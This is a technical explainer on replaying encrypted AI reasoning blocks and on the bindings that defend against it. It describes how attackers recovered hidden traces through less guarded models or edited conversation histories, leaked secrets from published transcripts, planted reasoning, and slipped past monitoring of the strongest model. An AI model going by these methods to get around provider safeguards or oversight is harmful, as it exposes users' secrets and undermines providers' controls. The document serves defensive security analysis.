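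A provider should rotate its keys, periodically switching to a new key for new blocks. It normally keeps the old keys so that customers can continue old conversations, and puts a key number in each block's header so that the server can select the right key. Rotation limits how much a single stolen key exposes, and deleting an old key makes the blocks that depend on it permanently unreadable. With AES-GCM, the nonce length is another reason to rotate keys.

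### When a global key runs out of nonces

Suppose a server encrypts two traces with the same key and the same nonce. The keystreams are then identical, and they cancel out when someone combines the two ciphertexts by XOR:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two traces are encrypted with the same key and nonce, anyone who knows or guesses part of one can read the same part of the other. The damage to integrity is worse. NIST warns that an attacker can probably recover the secret number used to compute authentication tags, and could then replace the text of a known trace with any other text of the same length and compute a valid tag for it. A draft by the IRTF, a research body for internet standards, therefore allows each pair of key and nonce to be used only once.

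Many independent servers can't easily coordinate which numbers each one uses, so they commonly choose nonces at random and rely on repeats being rare. Among n random nonces there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2⁹⁶. NIST wants the chance of any repeat to be at most 1 in 2³², and for random nonces it caps encryptions at 2³² per key across all machines. At the cap, the chance of a repeat is about 2⁶³/2⁹⁶, or 1 in 2³³, which is within the limit. A post on the AWS Security Blog gives the same cap as an example of when to rotate a key.

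If a provider issued one billion blocks a day under one global key, the key would reach the 2³² cap (about 4.3 billion blocks) after about 4.3 days. The real figures aren't public, but a service with many millions of users could plausibly issue that many, since their software may produce twenty blocks per task.

The risk does not jump on the fifth day. After a year with the same key, the chance that any nonce has repeated is about 1 in 1.2 million, and it would take roughly 900 years to reach 50%. An attacker would also need both matching blocks, which will usually belong to different customers. Someone who collected 151 million blocks, as many as the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, would have about a 1 in 7 trillion chance of having such a pair. Green's remark about short nonces therefore describes a thin safety margin more than a practical attack. The margin is still poor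 for a key that protects everyone, and it is easy to fix.

Derived keys remove the problem because repeating a nonce is harmful only when both uses share a key. If the billion daily blocks come from a million accounts with 1,000 blocks each, each account's key takes nearly 12,000 years to reach the cap. The chance of a harmful repeat anywhere in the system during the first year falls to about 1 in 1.2 trillion.

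Some customers are more active than others, and one that receives 50 million blocks a day would reach the cap in 86 days. The provider can avoid this by adding the month to the label, which gives every account a new key each month. Having many keys does help an attacker who only needs to break one of them, a case the IRTF draft covers separately. With a million 128-bit keys, the expected search falls from about 2¹²⁷ attempts to about 2¹⁰⁷, which is still infeasible.

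A provider that prefers a global key can replace it every day. Each key would then encrypt one billion blocks, less than a quarter of the cap, but the server would have to keep 365 old keys to read a year's blocks. The provider could also use longer random nonces with an algorithm that supports them. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that the server check that each random nonce is unique before it issues a block, but this would be awkward because all servers would have to consult a shared list.

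The cap also doesn't apply if servers build their 96-bit nonces from a machine number and a counter. NIST permits this as long as no two machines share a number and no counter starts over after a power failure. Anthropic may well build its nonces this way, since Green reported only their length.

OpenAI's blocks would largely avoid the problem if they do follow Fernet. Fernet's random starting values have 128 bits, so at a billion blocks a day it would take about 770 years to reach the same chance of a repeat. A repeat would also do less harm, showing at most whether two traces begin with the same text. It wouldn't help anyone forge a block, because Fernet's tag depends on a separate key.

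## Replay of encrypted blocks outside their original conversation

Sound encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering a block, but it doesn't stop replay, which means sending a valid, unaltered block to the server again in a different context. The potential harm depends on the block's portability, meaning how far outside its original conversation it still works.

### Three kinds of portability

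Panfilov and colleagues distinguish portability across sessions, users and models. Each kind has honest uses, which helps explain why providers allowed it.

| Portability | What the server accepts | Honest use | Adversary it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across sessions | A block in another conversation, or at another point in the same one | Branching a conversation or shortening its history | Distiller |
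| Across users | A block from an account that didn't originally receive it | Spreading requests over several accounts, or changing accounts | Finder and planter |
| Across models | A block that a different model wrote | Switching to a cheaper model partway through a task | Distiller and finder |

Customers can edit their own history if encrypted blocks are portable across sessions. A long task can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many applications use compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary. The blocks from recent turns then follow a different history from the one the model received when it wrote them. A server that required the exact original text would reject these blocks, but dropping that requirement lets a distiller place a genuine block in an invented conversation.

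Developers on OpenAI's forum have described several reasons to move blocks between accounts or services. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, one asks whether a conversation could go to OpenAI, then to the intermediary OpenRouter and then to Microsoft's Azure cloud, to balance the load. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer wanted to switch projects partway through a conversation and to resume conversations after 30 days. Finders and planters need blocks that work across users because their attacks involve someone else's account.

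Model switches are common too. Anthropic notes that some happen automatically, either through a router or as a fallback after one model refuses a request. If the new model can read the old one's blocks, it continues from the earlier reasoning. Otherwise it has only the visible conversation.

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested which models could read one another's blocks. Every Gemini model they tested could read blocks from every other. The Claude models could also read one another's blocks, except for Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier generations, but the earlier models couldn't read blocks from GPT-5.6. Anthropic had already restricted portability for one model, so full portability was not technically necessary.

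### Green's tests in May 2026

Matthew Green's post on Cryptography Engineering brought the problem to public attention. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, altered blocks had always produced an error, but unaltered ones did not, even when Green sent them in a different order, in another session or from another account. At OpenAI he could also move blocks between models, while the Claude models "got fussy". The Claude result differs from what Panfilov and colleagues found two months later, and neither source explains why.

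The absence of an error proved only that the server had accepted the block. The model might still have ignored the trace, and most of Green's replays had no visible effect. In one case, however, Green took a block from a GPT-5.5 session that had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a new session under a different account. The model wrote out the same number although no question called for it, so it must have been reading the trace.

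Green couldn't turn this into a reliable way of extracting secrets. He asked models to think about sensitive data but not reveal it, then replayed the blocks in sessions where he encouraged the models to reveal the data. The models mostly still followed the original instruction. Green suspected some other wording would work but didn't find it.

Green reported the results through the companies' bug-bounty programs. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and Green sent his scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision "fine" but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. Panfilov and colleagues later attributed the "no security implications" view to the providers generally, but in Green's account only Anthropic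 expressed it.

Anthropic's reply was defensible given the evidence it had. Green had mainly shown that a model could repeat information from a trace he had prompted it to write. But Anthropic's September account of misuse describes Moonshot and DeepSeek recovering traces from saved blocks in campaigns between May and July, so replay was in serious use within about two months of Green's report, and possibly before it.

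### Why the weakest reader matters

Panfilov and colleagues recovered traces from all three providers in July 2026 and published their study in August. They describe the flaw as a tamper check that authenticated a block's content but not its context.

Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, and they add filters that watch for such requests. These safeguards apply only when the strong model handles the block. Once other models can read it, its protection falls to that of the least guarded one:

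protection of a block = min s(m), over all models m that can read it

Here s(m) is how well model m, with its filters, resists attempts to extract a trace. In an invented example, the model that wrote a trace reveals it in one attempt in 100,000, and a cheap model from the same provider reveals it in one in ten. An attacker who can choose between them can use the cheap model and succeed in one attempt in ten. The cheap model doesn't need to be able to solve the original problem, because copying a solution is much easier than finding one.

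More safety training for the strongest model therefore does little to protect its traces while a weaker model can read them. A new release can also weaken the protection of blocks that customers already hold. When OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 models compatible with earlier generations, the new models could potentially read every old block, and the least guarded of them could make those blocks less secure long after they were encrypted.

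Monitoring has the same gap. A provider that watches for suspicious requests to its strongest model may see nothing unusual, because the attacker recovers the reasoning elsewhere. An attacker who takes the block from a published transcript doesn't need to contact that model.

One fixed approach worked on all of the Claude models in the programming test described below, but OpenAI's models required repeated attempts and several variations, partly because OpenAI's safeguards interfered.

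### How faithful the recovered text was

The researchers had no original traces to check the recovered ones against, so they compared lengths. They gave each of 17 models 120 competitive programming problems and recorded how many reasoning tokens the provider billed for. They then recovered each trace and counted its tokens using the model that had produced it, because models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

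Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of recovered to billed reasoning tokens was 1.00 for all three providers, and that between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the billed length. The recovered traces contained roughly five times as much reasoning as the summaries available to customers.

The matching lengths are indirect evidence, because a wrong digit or a changed variable name may leave the length unchanged. The method also assumes that the billed figure is exact. Still, a model that was summarizing or inventing traces would be unlikely to match the right length across about 2,000 cases. These cases were all programming problems, so they are weaker evidence about the long working sessions in which people's passwords turn up.

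Some recovered texts had features that a model making up a neat explanation would probably have avoided. For a geometry problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, the Claude summary described an orderly derivation, but in the recovered trace Claude began by recognizing the problem and stating the answer, 60, before any calculation. Traces from GPT-5 included barely grammatical passages, which Panfilov and colleagues found similar to ones Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025.

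A few wrong words matter less to a distiller than the price. Panfilov and colleagues estimate that reading 10,000 traces with a small Claude model would have cost about $720 at standard rates, or 7.2 cents per trace, assuming 12,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens for each. The estimate leaves out failed attempts, banned accounts and the cost of producing the traces, which someone else has already paid if the blocks come from published transcripts.

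### Secrets in published transcripts

Developers publish transcripts of AI agents' work so that others can check or continue it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these transcripts from GitHub and Hugging Face. They contained 315,320 readable blocks from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, an average of 47 per transcript. After recovering the text, the researchers used a language model to flag private information and deleted the secrets after counting them.

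They found a leak in 1,028 blocks (0.3%), spread over 328 sessions (4.9%). The session rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to publish a transcript, since a small risk per block accumulates over a long session. The sample also included benchmark runs in which the agent had received the details of an invented person, so some of the personal data was fictional.

Real user sessions yielded 704 separate pieces of private information. Besides the passwords and API keys, these included 24 access tokens, seven private cryptographic keys and 36 postal addresses. Of the 704, 64 did not appear anywhere in the visible chat.

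The other 640 did appear in the transcript, so anyone who found it could have copied them without recovering any reasoning. Replay added 10% to what these sessions already exposed. That is much less than a reader would expect from the headline counts, although even a careful reader of the transcript could not have found these additional items. The 640 matches are also evidence that the recovered text is accurate, at least where the model reading the block had not seen the chat.

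Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the model may have brought in the 64 hidden items from its memory of earlier conversations, or that the user may have removed them from the visible text before publishing it. Without the original traces, it is also hard to rule out that the reading model garbled or invented a few.

Even a user who had noticed the danger could not have removed only the sensitive values from the blocks. Searching the encrypted text for a password finds nothing, and blanking out part of a block makes the tamper check fail. The user could only delete the whole block, including the harmless reasoning. Asking the model to anonymize the session could make the problem worse, because the model might list the sensitive values in a new trace, as the coding assistant did when asked to remove a project's passwords.

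Anthropic now advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to remove every thinking block after the point where the secret first appeared. That works when the user knows where the secret entered, but not for something the model took from memory, which may have no visible starting point. Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing all reasoning blocks before sharing a transcript and treating any secrets in blocks already shared as exposed. For a password, that means changing it, since deleting the transcript doesn't remove copies others have downloaded.

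### Conflicting evidence about OpenAI

The search of public transcripts depended on encrypted blocks working outside the accounts that produced them, because the blocks had come from strangers. However, some OpenAI customers had found that their own blocks stopped working when they changed accounts.

Kankute and colleagues traced LiteLLM's failures in February 2026 to encrypted blocks that reached a different OpenAI organization than the one that created them. The failures became more frequent as customers spread their requests over more deployments, because a follow-up request was then more likely to reach the wrong one.

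A user in the undated forum thread *Codex App* got the same organization-mismatch error. After reaching a usage limit in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key belonging to a personal organization. The user could not continue the old session, and pasting its visible text into a new one lost detail. *Unable to use apikey to resume a session that was chatgpt* describes the same switch, but the error there reported only that the server could not verify the content.

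Schmalbach's *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem* describes similar failures at services that distribute customers' requests among many ChatGPT subscriptions. Some users who changed channels partway through a conversation had to start again. Like the second forum thread, these failures are weaker evidence of an organization check, because the message didn't name an organization.

However, Green's social security number passed from one OpenAI account to another in May, and Panfilov and colleagues read blocks from strangers' GPT sessions in July. The contents were recovered in both cases, so the server did more than accept the blocks and silently discard them. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce Green's report, but that doesn't settle the matter, since Panfilov and colleagues obtained the same kind of result.

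The discrepancy remains unexplained. Customers were also uncertain whether a block would work in another account. In *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a commenter had posted a sample block for others to try in their own accounts, but nobody had done so. Whatever the explanation for the discrepancy, a check that covers only some requests is a poor defense, because an attacker can look for a request that gets through and honest customers trigger the check by accident.

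### After the disclosure

Panfilov and colleagues informed Microsoft, Hugging Face and the three providers before publishing. All three providers acknowledged the report. The researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, and by August they could not repeat their programming test. According to the researchers, the providers had largely fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by tying each block to its conversation and the model that wrote it.

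In December 2026, Anthropic's documentation still listed Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families as able to read one another's encrypted blocks. The reported attacks on these models must therefore have failed at least partly for some reason other than a strict separation between them.

Anthropic has also changed its assessment of replay. In explaining its newer checks, it acknowledges that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and it now calls such editing a common technique in large-scale distillation. It began enforcing a check on the preceding conversation, starting with accounts created on or after August 31, three months after Green published Anthropic's reply that replays had no security implications.

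## Tying an encrypted block to its account, model and conversation

Context binding limits where an encrypted block works. When the server encrypts a trace, it also records details such as the customer's account, the model or the conversation so far. When the block comes back, the server compares those details with the new request and rejects the block if they differ. Panfilov and colleagues proposed a form of context binding alongside their attack in August 2026, and Anthropic began enforcing its own version at the end of that month.

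### The account number as associated data

The simplest binding uses the account alone. Panfilov and colleagues recommend putting an account number in the associated data of every block. The server can identify the account making each request, so it can check the number without a stored record of the conversation.

The number that identifies the account has to be stable. An API key would be a poor choice because customers replace their keys regularly and would lose their old reasoning each time. It also helps if the server can read the number in the block and compare it with the caller's. If the server only feeds the caller's number into the tag check, a stolen block and a damaged one fail in the same way. Comparing the numbers lets the provider distinguish these cases and make exceptions for a company that owns several accounts.

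An account check stops the finder and the planter but not a distiller who stays in one account, so the server also has to check the conversation.

### A hash chain through the conversation

For this, Panfilov and colleagues propose a hash chain, in which each block depends on the one before it. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, usually 256 bits long. The same text always gives the same string, any change gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same result. Their equation is:

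τₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(τₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

- H is the hash function, and ∥ joins strings end to end.
- user_id identifies the account, and session_id the conversation.
- τₙ is the reasoning in block n.
- salt₁ and salt₂ are extra values that the server mixes in before hashing. The proposal doesn't say how to choose them. If they are secret, a client can't test a guess about a trace by hashing the guess.
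- τₙ₊₁ is the result, which the server puts in the associated data of block n + 1.

The equation uses τ both for the reasoning in one block and for the hash attached to the next. It is clearer to write r for the reasoning and L, for link, for the hash:

Lₙ₊₁ = H(user_id ∥ session_id ∥ H(rₙ ∥ salt₂) ∥ salt₁)

The first block has no predecessor, and the proposal gives no starting value. *VCT* (2026), a separate design for verifiable chat transcripts, starts its hash chains with a string of zeros, which would work here too.

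Suppose account 42 opens conversation 77 and asks a model to check the bill for office chairs. The model produces three reasoning traces and makes a function call after each of the first two. The hash values below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Block | Reasoning (r) | H(r ∥ salt₂) | Link in the block's associated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need the original order." | 7c1e | L₁ = H(42 ∥ 77 ∥ 0000 ∥ salt₁) = 52d0 |
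| 2 | "Order found. Now the supplier's details." | b39a | L₂ = H(42 ∥ 77 ∥ 7c1e ∥ salt₁) = e84f |
| 3 | "Supplier and amount match the order. Safe to pay." | 1f66 | L₃ = H(42 ∥ 77 ∥ b39a ∥ salt₁) = 90a7 |

When the client returns all three blocks, the server computes 52d0 and uses it as associated data to open block 1. It hashes the recovered reasoning to get 7c1e, computes e84f from that and uses it to open block 2. It then hashes the reasoning in block 2 to get b39a, computes 90a7 from that and uses it to open block 3.

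The dishonest employee tries to reuse "Safe to pay". If the employee deletes block 2, the server checks block 3 using e84f, the value after block 1. Block 3's tag was made with 90a7, so the check fails. Block 3 also fails if it is sent alone in a new conversation, because the server starts from zeros there. If the employee sends the whole sequence from account 57, every link changes, so even block 1 fails.

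### Gaps in the chain

Block 1 is much less protected than the others, because its link depends only on the account, the conversation number and the zeros. On a stateless API, the client has to send the conversation number back, so a distiller can put block 1 in an invented conversation, label that conversation 77 and pass the check. A distiller who asks one question per conversation and collects one trace from each gets only first blocks, all of which have this weaker protection.

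The equation also leaves out the visible messages, so the employee could keep all three blocks in order but swap the chair bill for a forged one, and every link would still match. Panfilov and colleagues probably mean to cover the messages, since they describe the chain as binding each user turn too. Elsewhere they recommend including the exact prompt and all earlier messages in the tag calculation, which would close both gaps because even block 1 would then depend on the original question.

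A stateless server can check a whole conversation history without storing it. The client sends the full history with each request, so the server can hash the text before a block when it issues the block, then hash it again when the block returns and compare the two. It doesn't need a conversation number. Hashing takes a tiny fraction of the computation a model needs to read the same text. The main drawback is that honest customers who edit their history will also fail the check, because any edit changes the hash.

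Even a check on the full history doesn't stop someone who replays a complete conversation in order, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge for their chain. A distiller can resend the original conversation unchanged and add a message asking the model to copy out its earlier reasoning. Every block is in its proper place, so the outcome depends on whether the model refuses. The researchers argue that the chain still makes attacks take much more work, because the attacker needs a whole session instead of one block. That is true of a long agent session with dozens of blocks, but there is almost no extra work when the session is one question and one trace.

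### Dropping old turns

Panfilov and colleagues list four properties that a chained scheme could have:

- P1, reasoning ordinality: if block Y depends on block X, the server can verify that X came first.
- P2, full reasoning integrity: block X comes directly after block X − 1, with nothing missing in between.
- P3, leak monitoring: the provider continually searches for word-for-word matches between published text and recovered reasoning that reaches it through support or abuse reports, and flags the account.
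- P4, non-replayability: the server never accepts the same block twice, in any conversation.

P3 is a monitoring routine and doesn't affect whether a block is valid. The chain enforces P2, since deleting one block breaks the next link. This is a problem for compaction, because the server would have to recompute every later link when it removed blocks. P1 is enough for compaction, since it only requires the surviving blocks to stay in order.

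To get P1 cheaply, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses many hashes into one. Take a conversation with four blocks, whose hashes are h₁ to h₄. The server combines them in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∥ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∥ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ∥ h₃₄)

The provider stores only the root. Suppose the client then compacts the first two turns and deletes blocks 1 and 2. Its next request contains blocks 3 and 4 and the hash h₁₂. The server hashes the two blocks, combines the results into h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ and h₃₄ together, and compares the result with the stored root. A match proves that both blocks belong to this conversation, in this order and with nothing missing between them. The proof stays short in long conversations. If only one of 1,000 blocks remained, the client would send about ten 32-byte hashes with it.

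Customers also branch conversations by going back to an earlier point and asking something else. In the proposal, a branch inherits the history up to that point and then grows separately. *VCT* describes a similar idea in more detail. It puts the last hash of every branch into a tree for the conversation, and the root of each conversation's tree into a tree for the account.

Storing roots makes the API slightly stateful. The storage is small, about 32 gigabytes for a billion conversations, but every data center that might handle the next request needs the current root.

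Allowing compaction also weakens the binding between a block and its conversation, because the client writes the summary that replaces the deleted turns. The tree proves that the surviving blocks are genuine and in order, but a distiller could still replace the start of a conversation with a summary of turns that never happened. The provider can prevent this by writing the summary itself.

### Accepting each block only once

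Of the four properties, only P4 would block the replay of a complete conversation, but it conflicts with stateless APIs, which require the client to resend earlier blocks with each request. In a task with twenty function calls, the client sends block 1 twenty times, block 2 nineteen times, and so on, for a total of 210 submissions, 190 of which are repeats. A server that enforced P4 literally would reject block 1 in the third request, when the client sends it for the second time.

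P4 also requires a list of every block the server has accepted. At a billion blocks a day, 16-byte identifiers would fill about 5.8 terabytes a year, which a large provider can easily store. Keeping the list consistent is harder, since two data centers could accept the same block at the same moment. Retries are also a problem, because an honest client can't repeat its request if the connection fails after the server has marked the blocks as used.

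A looser rule would allow only one continuation from each conversation state. Honest clients could keep resending old blocks, while a distiller would get one extraction attempt per state. But customers could no longer branch a conversation or ask for a second answer, and the server would still need memory.

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest a more practical measure, in which the provider watches for accounts that submit the same block in many unrelated conversations and revokes that block. The provider then needs to keep a list of only the revoked blocks.

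### What each binding stops

The table treats each binding as if it were the only one in force.

| Binding | Distiller | Finder | Planter | Device owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Can still read its own traces, but can't move them to a new account | Stopped | Stopped, unless the victim shares the account | No effect |
| Conversation number and previous reasoning | Has to keep blocks in order; first blocks remain portable | Can replay a complete transcript | Has to produce the block within the shared session, but can edit the visible text afterward | No effect |
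| Everything before the block | Can only add messages at the end | Can replay a complete transcript and add a message | Has to leave the text that caused the instruction in view | No effect |
| Model | Can't use a less guarded model | Can't use a less guarded model | Stopped only if the victim's model can't read the block | No effect |
| Single use (P4) | Gets one attempt per block | Stopped if the owner has already returned the block | Not stopped if the victim is the first to return the block | No effect |

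These bindings don't stop the device owner, who attacks the memory that holds the readable trace and never has to submit a block. Against the other three attackers, the bindings work best together. If a provider checks the account, the model and everything before the block, a distiller has to add a message to the original conversation and persuade the original model, or another permitted reader, to reveal the trace.

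The model check has to be separate from the hash chain. Panfilov and colleagues leave the model out of the chain so that customers can switch to a cheaper one partway through a conversation, but they also suggest rejecting blocks from other models as an extra safeguard. A provider can't fully support switching and also reject those blocks, because the same switch lets an attacker have a weaker model read the block.

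### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic calls its system preserved thinking. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it checks the conversation, the model and the account.

The check on the conversation is called the prefix check. Anthropic compares the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message with what came before the block when Claude wrote it. A request may add to the end of the conversation, but if it changes anything earlier, the API returns an error that the block is "bound to a different conversation". According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the error usually also includes what changed, such as the tools or the first message that differs.

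The server needs separate fingerprints of the system prompt, the tools and the messages to name the change in that error. If it only included one hash of the history in the tag check, an edited history would make the check fail without showing why. On a stateless API, the block probably carries the fingerprints. A damaged block produces a shorter error, so the server can evidently distinguish tampering from a change of context.

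Clients may leave out old reasoning in some cases, but Anthropic doesn't let them remove a block from between two that they keep. This rule is close to P2 for the part of the conversation that remains.

The rules differ by model. The table shows them for Anthropic's own API in December 2026; "new accounts" are those created on or after August 31, 2026.

| Model | Other models that can read its blocks | Prefix check when this model handles the request | Blocks work only in their own or a linked account |
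|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Each other | All accounts | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | New accounts | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | New accounts | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those families | Every Claude model | None | No |

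Among the newer models, reasoning can move to a stronger model but not to a weaker one. In July, an attacker could use Haiku 4.5, a small and less guarded model, to read a trace from Opus 4.8. Now only two models can read a trace from Fable 5.2, and both are among Anthropic's strongest.

The one-way rule is less useful against an attacker who plants reasoning, because the attacker wants to move it from a weaker model to a stronger one. In both demonstrations by Panfilov and colleagues, a small model wrote the planted block and a stronger one followed it. Every Claude model can still read blocks from Haiku 4.5, and those blocks work in any account. The prefix check should catch a planted block if the victim continues the conversation in Fable 5.2. Opus 4.8 doesn't run that check, so its users depend on defenses that Anthropic hasn't described.

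Anthropic first applied the prefix check to new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. Older accounts can still edit their history on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so a distiller who controls one avoids the check on those models. Anthropic made no exception for older accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November. Its *Release notes* (2026) announced the account restriction for both models at launch.

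An "account" is the customer's organization on the Claude API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, and a Google Cloud project on Google's managed service. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization. If a block comes from any other account, the API drops it and the model answers without that reasoning.

### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI and Google appear to have published nothing comparable. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes to its API between August and early November, and none of them concerns where encrypted reasoning is valid. A few reduce the need to edit a conversation's history, such as letting developers change GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort partway through a conversation or replace the tools in a running session of the newer Agents API. OpenAI presents these as features for long tasks, so they are little evidence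 of whether it binds blocks to their context.

OpenAI has evidently checked some context at times. Kankute and colleagues encountered its organization check in February, and the attacks that worked in July no longer worked by August. But developers have no public rules on which moves are safe.

OpenAI's compaction creates another string that needs protection. The server condenses a long conversation into an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, carries forward "key prior state and reasoning". If the item worked in any conversation, an attacker could replay it like an ordinary block.

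OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 models also encrypt the instructions that one agent gives another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Several developers reported that the receiving agent couldn't decrypt them, sometimes even when both agents used the same model. OpenAI hasn't explained these failures, which could come from a new context check or an ordinary bug.

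Google's Gemini API documentation, as of late August, describes a check for missing signatures. Gemini 3 models require the signature on the first function call in each step of the current turn, but the server doesn't validate signatures from earlier turns. The documentation gives no rule about accounts or conversations.

Google gives developers two placeholder strings that turn off signature validation, one of which is `skip_thought_signature_validator`. They are for function calls that came from another company's model or from the developer's own code. A placeholder contains no reasoning, so it can't expose a trace, but it lets a client present a function call that Gemini never made. The documented check seems meant to keep honest clients from accidentally losing reasoning. The July attacks on Gemini stopped working, so Google has presumably made an undocumented change.

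### What binding costs developers

Many applications routinely rewrite a conversation's history, and the prefix check makes each rewrite a potential error. Anthropic supports an alternative for the common cases:

| What the application does | What fails the check | Supported alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes old turns itself and keeps recent ones | The reasoning in the recent turns | Compaction on Anthropic's server |
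| Adds or removes a tool | All earlier reasoning | A tool change that the client adds partway through the conversation |
| Rewrites the system prompt | All earlier reasoning | A new system message later in the conversation |
| Inserts a reminder for one turn, then deletes it | Reasoning after the reminder | A system message that expires but stays in the history |
| Deletes old tool results to save space | Reasoning after the deletion | Context editing on Anthropic's server |

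The alternatives all leave the client's copy of the history intact. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the server removes the unwanted material just before the prompt reaches Claude. The client keeps sending the full conversation, so the prefix check passes.

Anthropic expects compaction to be the most common reason that developers have to change their software. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, notes that the simplest form, one summary followed by a new user message, never fails the check because no old blocks remain. Problems arise when an application also keeps the last few turns word for word. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, one form of server compaction can keep the reasoning in those turns under certain conditions. Developers who use the form that starts automatically at a set length lose that reasoning, even if they reinsert the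 recent turns.

Developers who can't adapt immediately can set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`. The API removes the blocks that fail, lists them in its response and continues. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for, but doesn't say by how much. It recommends the setting only as a stopgap. Dropping a block also reduces the savings from prompt caching, in which the server reuses earlier work on unchanged text, because the server has to reprocess everything after the missing block.

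Developers can also use the same setting in testing to find where their software edits the history. OpenRouter suggests running a session with it on and logging every dropped block. Anthropic publishes a prompt that has its coding agent, Claude Code, look for such edits.

A client that keeps every block can switch models without permanently losing the use of earlier reasoning. If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API drops the Fable blocks, and Opus works without them. When the conversation returns to Fable 5.1, the blocks work again. Switching after a refusal is less convenient, because Anthropic allows certain other models to take over but none of them can read the refusing model's reasoning.

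Switching to an unlinked account produces no error, but the next response is slower and more expensive. This disrupts customers less than OpenAI's organization check in February, which made requests fail. It is also easier to miss, since a developer may notice only that the model has become less consistent.

OpenRouter, an intermediary, says the provider serving a request determines whether Fable 5.1's prefix check applies. The same edited history could therefore succeed once and fail the next time. OpenRouter passes the error on to the developer, who has to fix it.

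### Blocks already in circulation

These checks don't protect blocks that developers published before binding existed. According to Panfilov and colleagues, those blocks contain no record of their account or conversation, so the server has nothing to compare. The researchers see only one remedy, which is for the provider to retire the old keys and refuse to open any block that depends on them, so that someone who finds a published transcript can't use its blocks. The provider should also delete the retired keys, because a thief who stole one could still use it.

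Retiring a key also affects honest customers. Someone who paused a long task keeps the visible conversation but loses the model's reasoning. To limit this loss, Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which the server accepts both old and new blocks. Customers who prove that they owned the original sessions could submit their stored transcripts in bulk and receive new blocks bound to their accounts.

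Proving ownership may be difficult. If the old blocks don't name an account, the provider has to check its own records of who made each request, which it may have deleted. Without a reliable check, someone who found a stranger's transcript could submit it and receive blocks bound to their own account. The old blocks also stay exposed until the transition ends, so extending it to help customers also gives finders more time to use those blocks.

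No provider appears to have announced retiring its old keys. Anthropic applied its account rule only to blocks from four recent models, and every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8 and its predecessors. Customers can continue their old conversations, but transcripts published before the summer depend for protection on the undocumented defenses that stopped the researchers in August.

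## Keeping the trace on the server or deleting it

Context binding limits where an encrypted block works, but the client still holds the block. A provider could instead keep the trace on its own server and give the client only an identifier, or delete the trace once the model has answered. Either way, a published transcript or a stolen laptop would not contain the trace, even in encrypted form.

### Looking up a stored trace

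A server that stores traces would normally handle the Paris weather query like this:

1. The model writes a trace and a call to `get_weather`. The server saves both in a database, together with the number of the account that made the request.
2. The server sends the client the function call and an identifier for the saved record.
3. The client runs the function and returns the temperature with the identifier.
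4. The server finds the record, checks that it belongs to the account making the request, and puts the trace back in its place in the conversation.

The identifier contains none of the reasoning. Someone who copies it from a published transcript and sends it from another account fails the check in step 4. Stealing the provider's encryption keys wouldn't help either. The identifier is useful only to someone who can also log in to the original account.

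The reasoning identifier should still be hard to guess, in case the account check has a bug. OpenAI's 2025 tutorial shows one made of the prefix `rs_` and 48 hexadecimal digits. The first eight digits encode the time of creation, and the last 16 also appear in the identifiers of the response and its message. About 20 of the others look random, which allows roughly 2⁸⁰ combinations, far too many to try through an API.

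Server storage also protects a trace's integrity without a tag. According to a September 2025 change note for Codex, reproduced with *Zero data retention (ZDR) usage* (2025), OpenAI's server loads the stored copy of an item when it receives the item's identifier and ignores any text the client sends with it.

An account check alone doesn't stop a distiller, because the distiller owns the account. Protection depends largely on how much of the conversation the identifier determines. OpenAI's `previous_response_id` loads the whole history, so the client can't put the trace in an invented conversation. But in the 2025 tutorial, developers could also refer to a single reasoning item by its identifier. A distiller could place that item among messages it chose, much as it could with an encrypted block.

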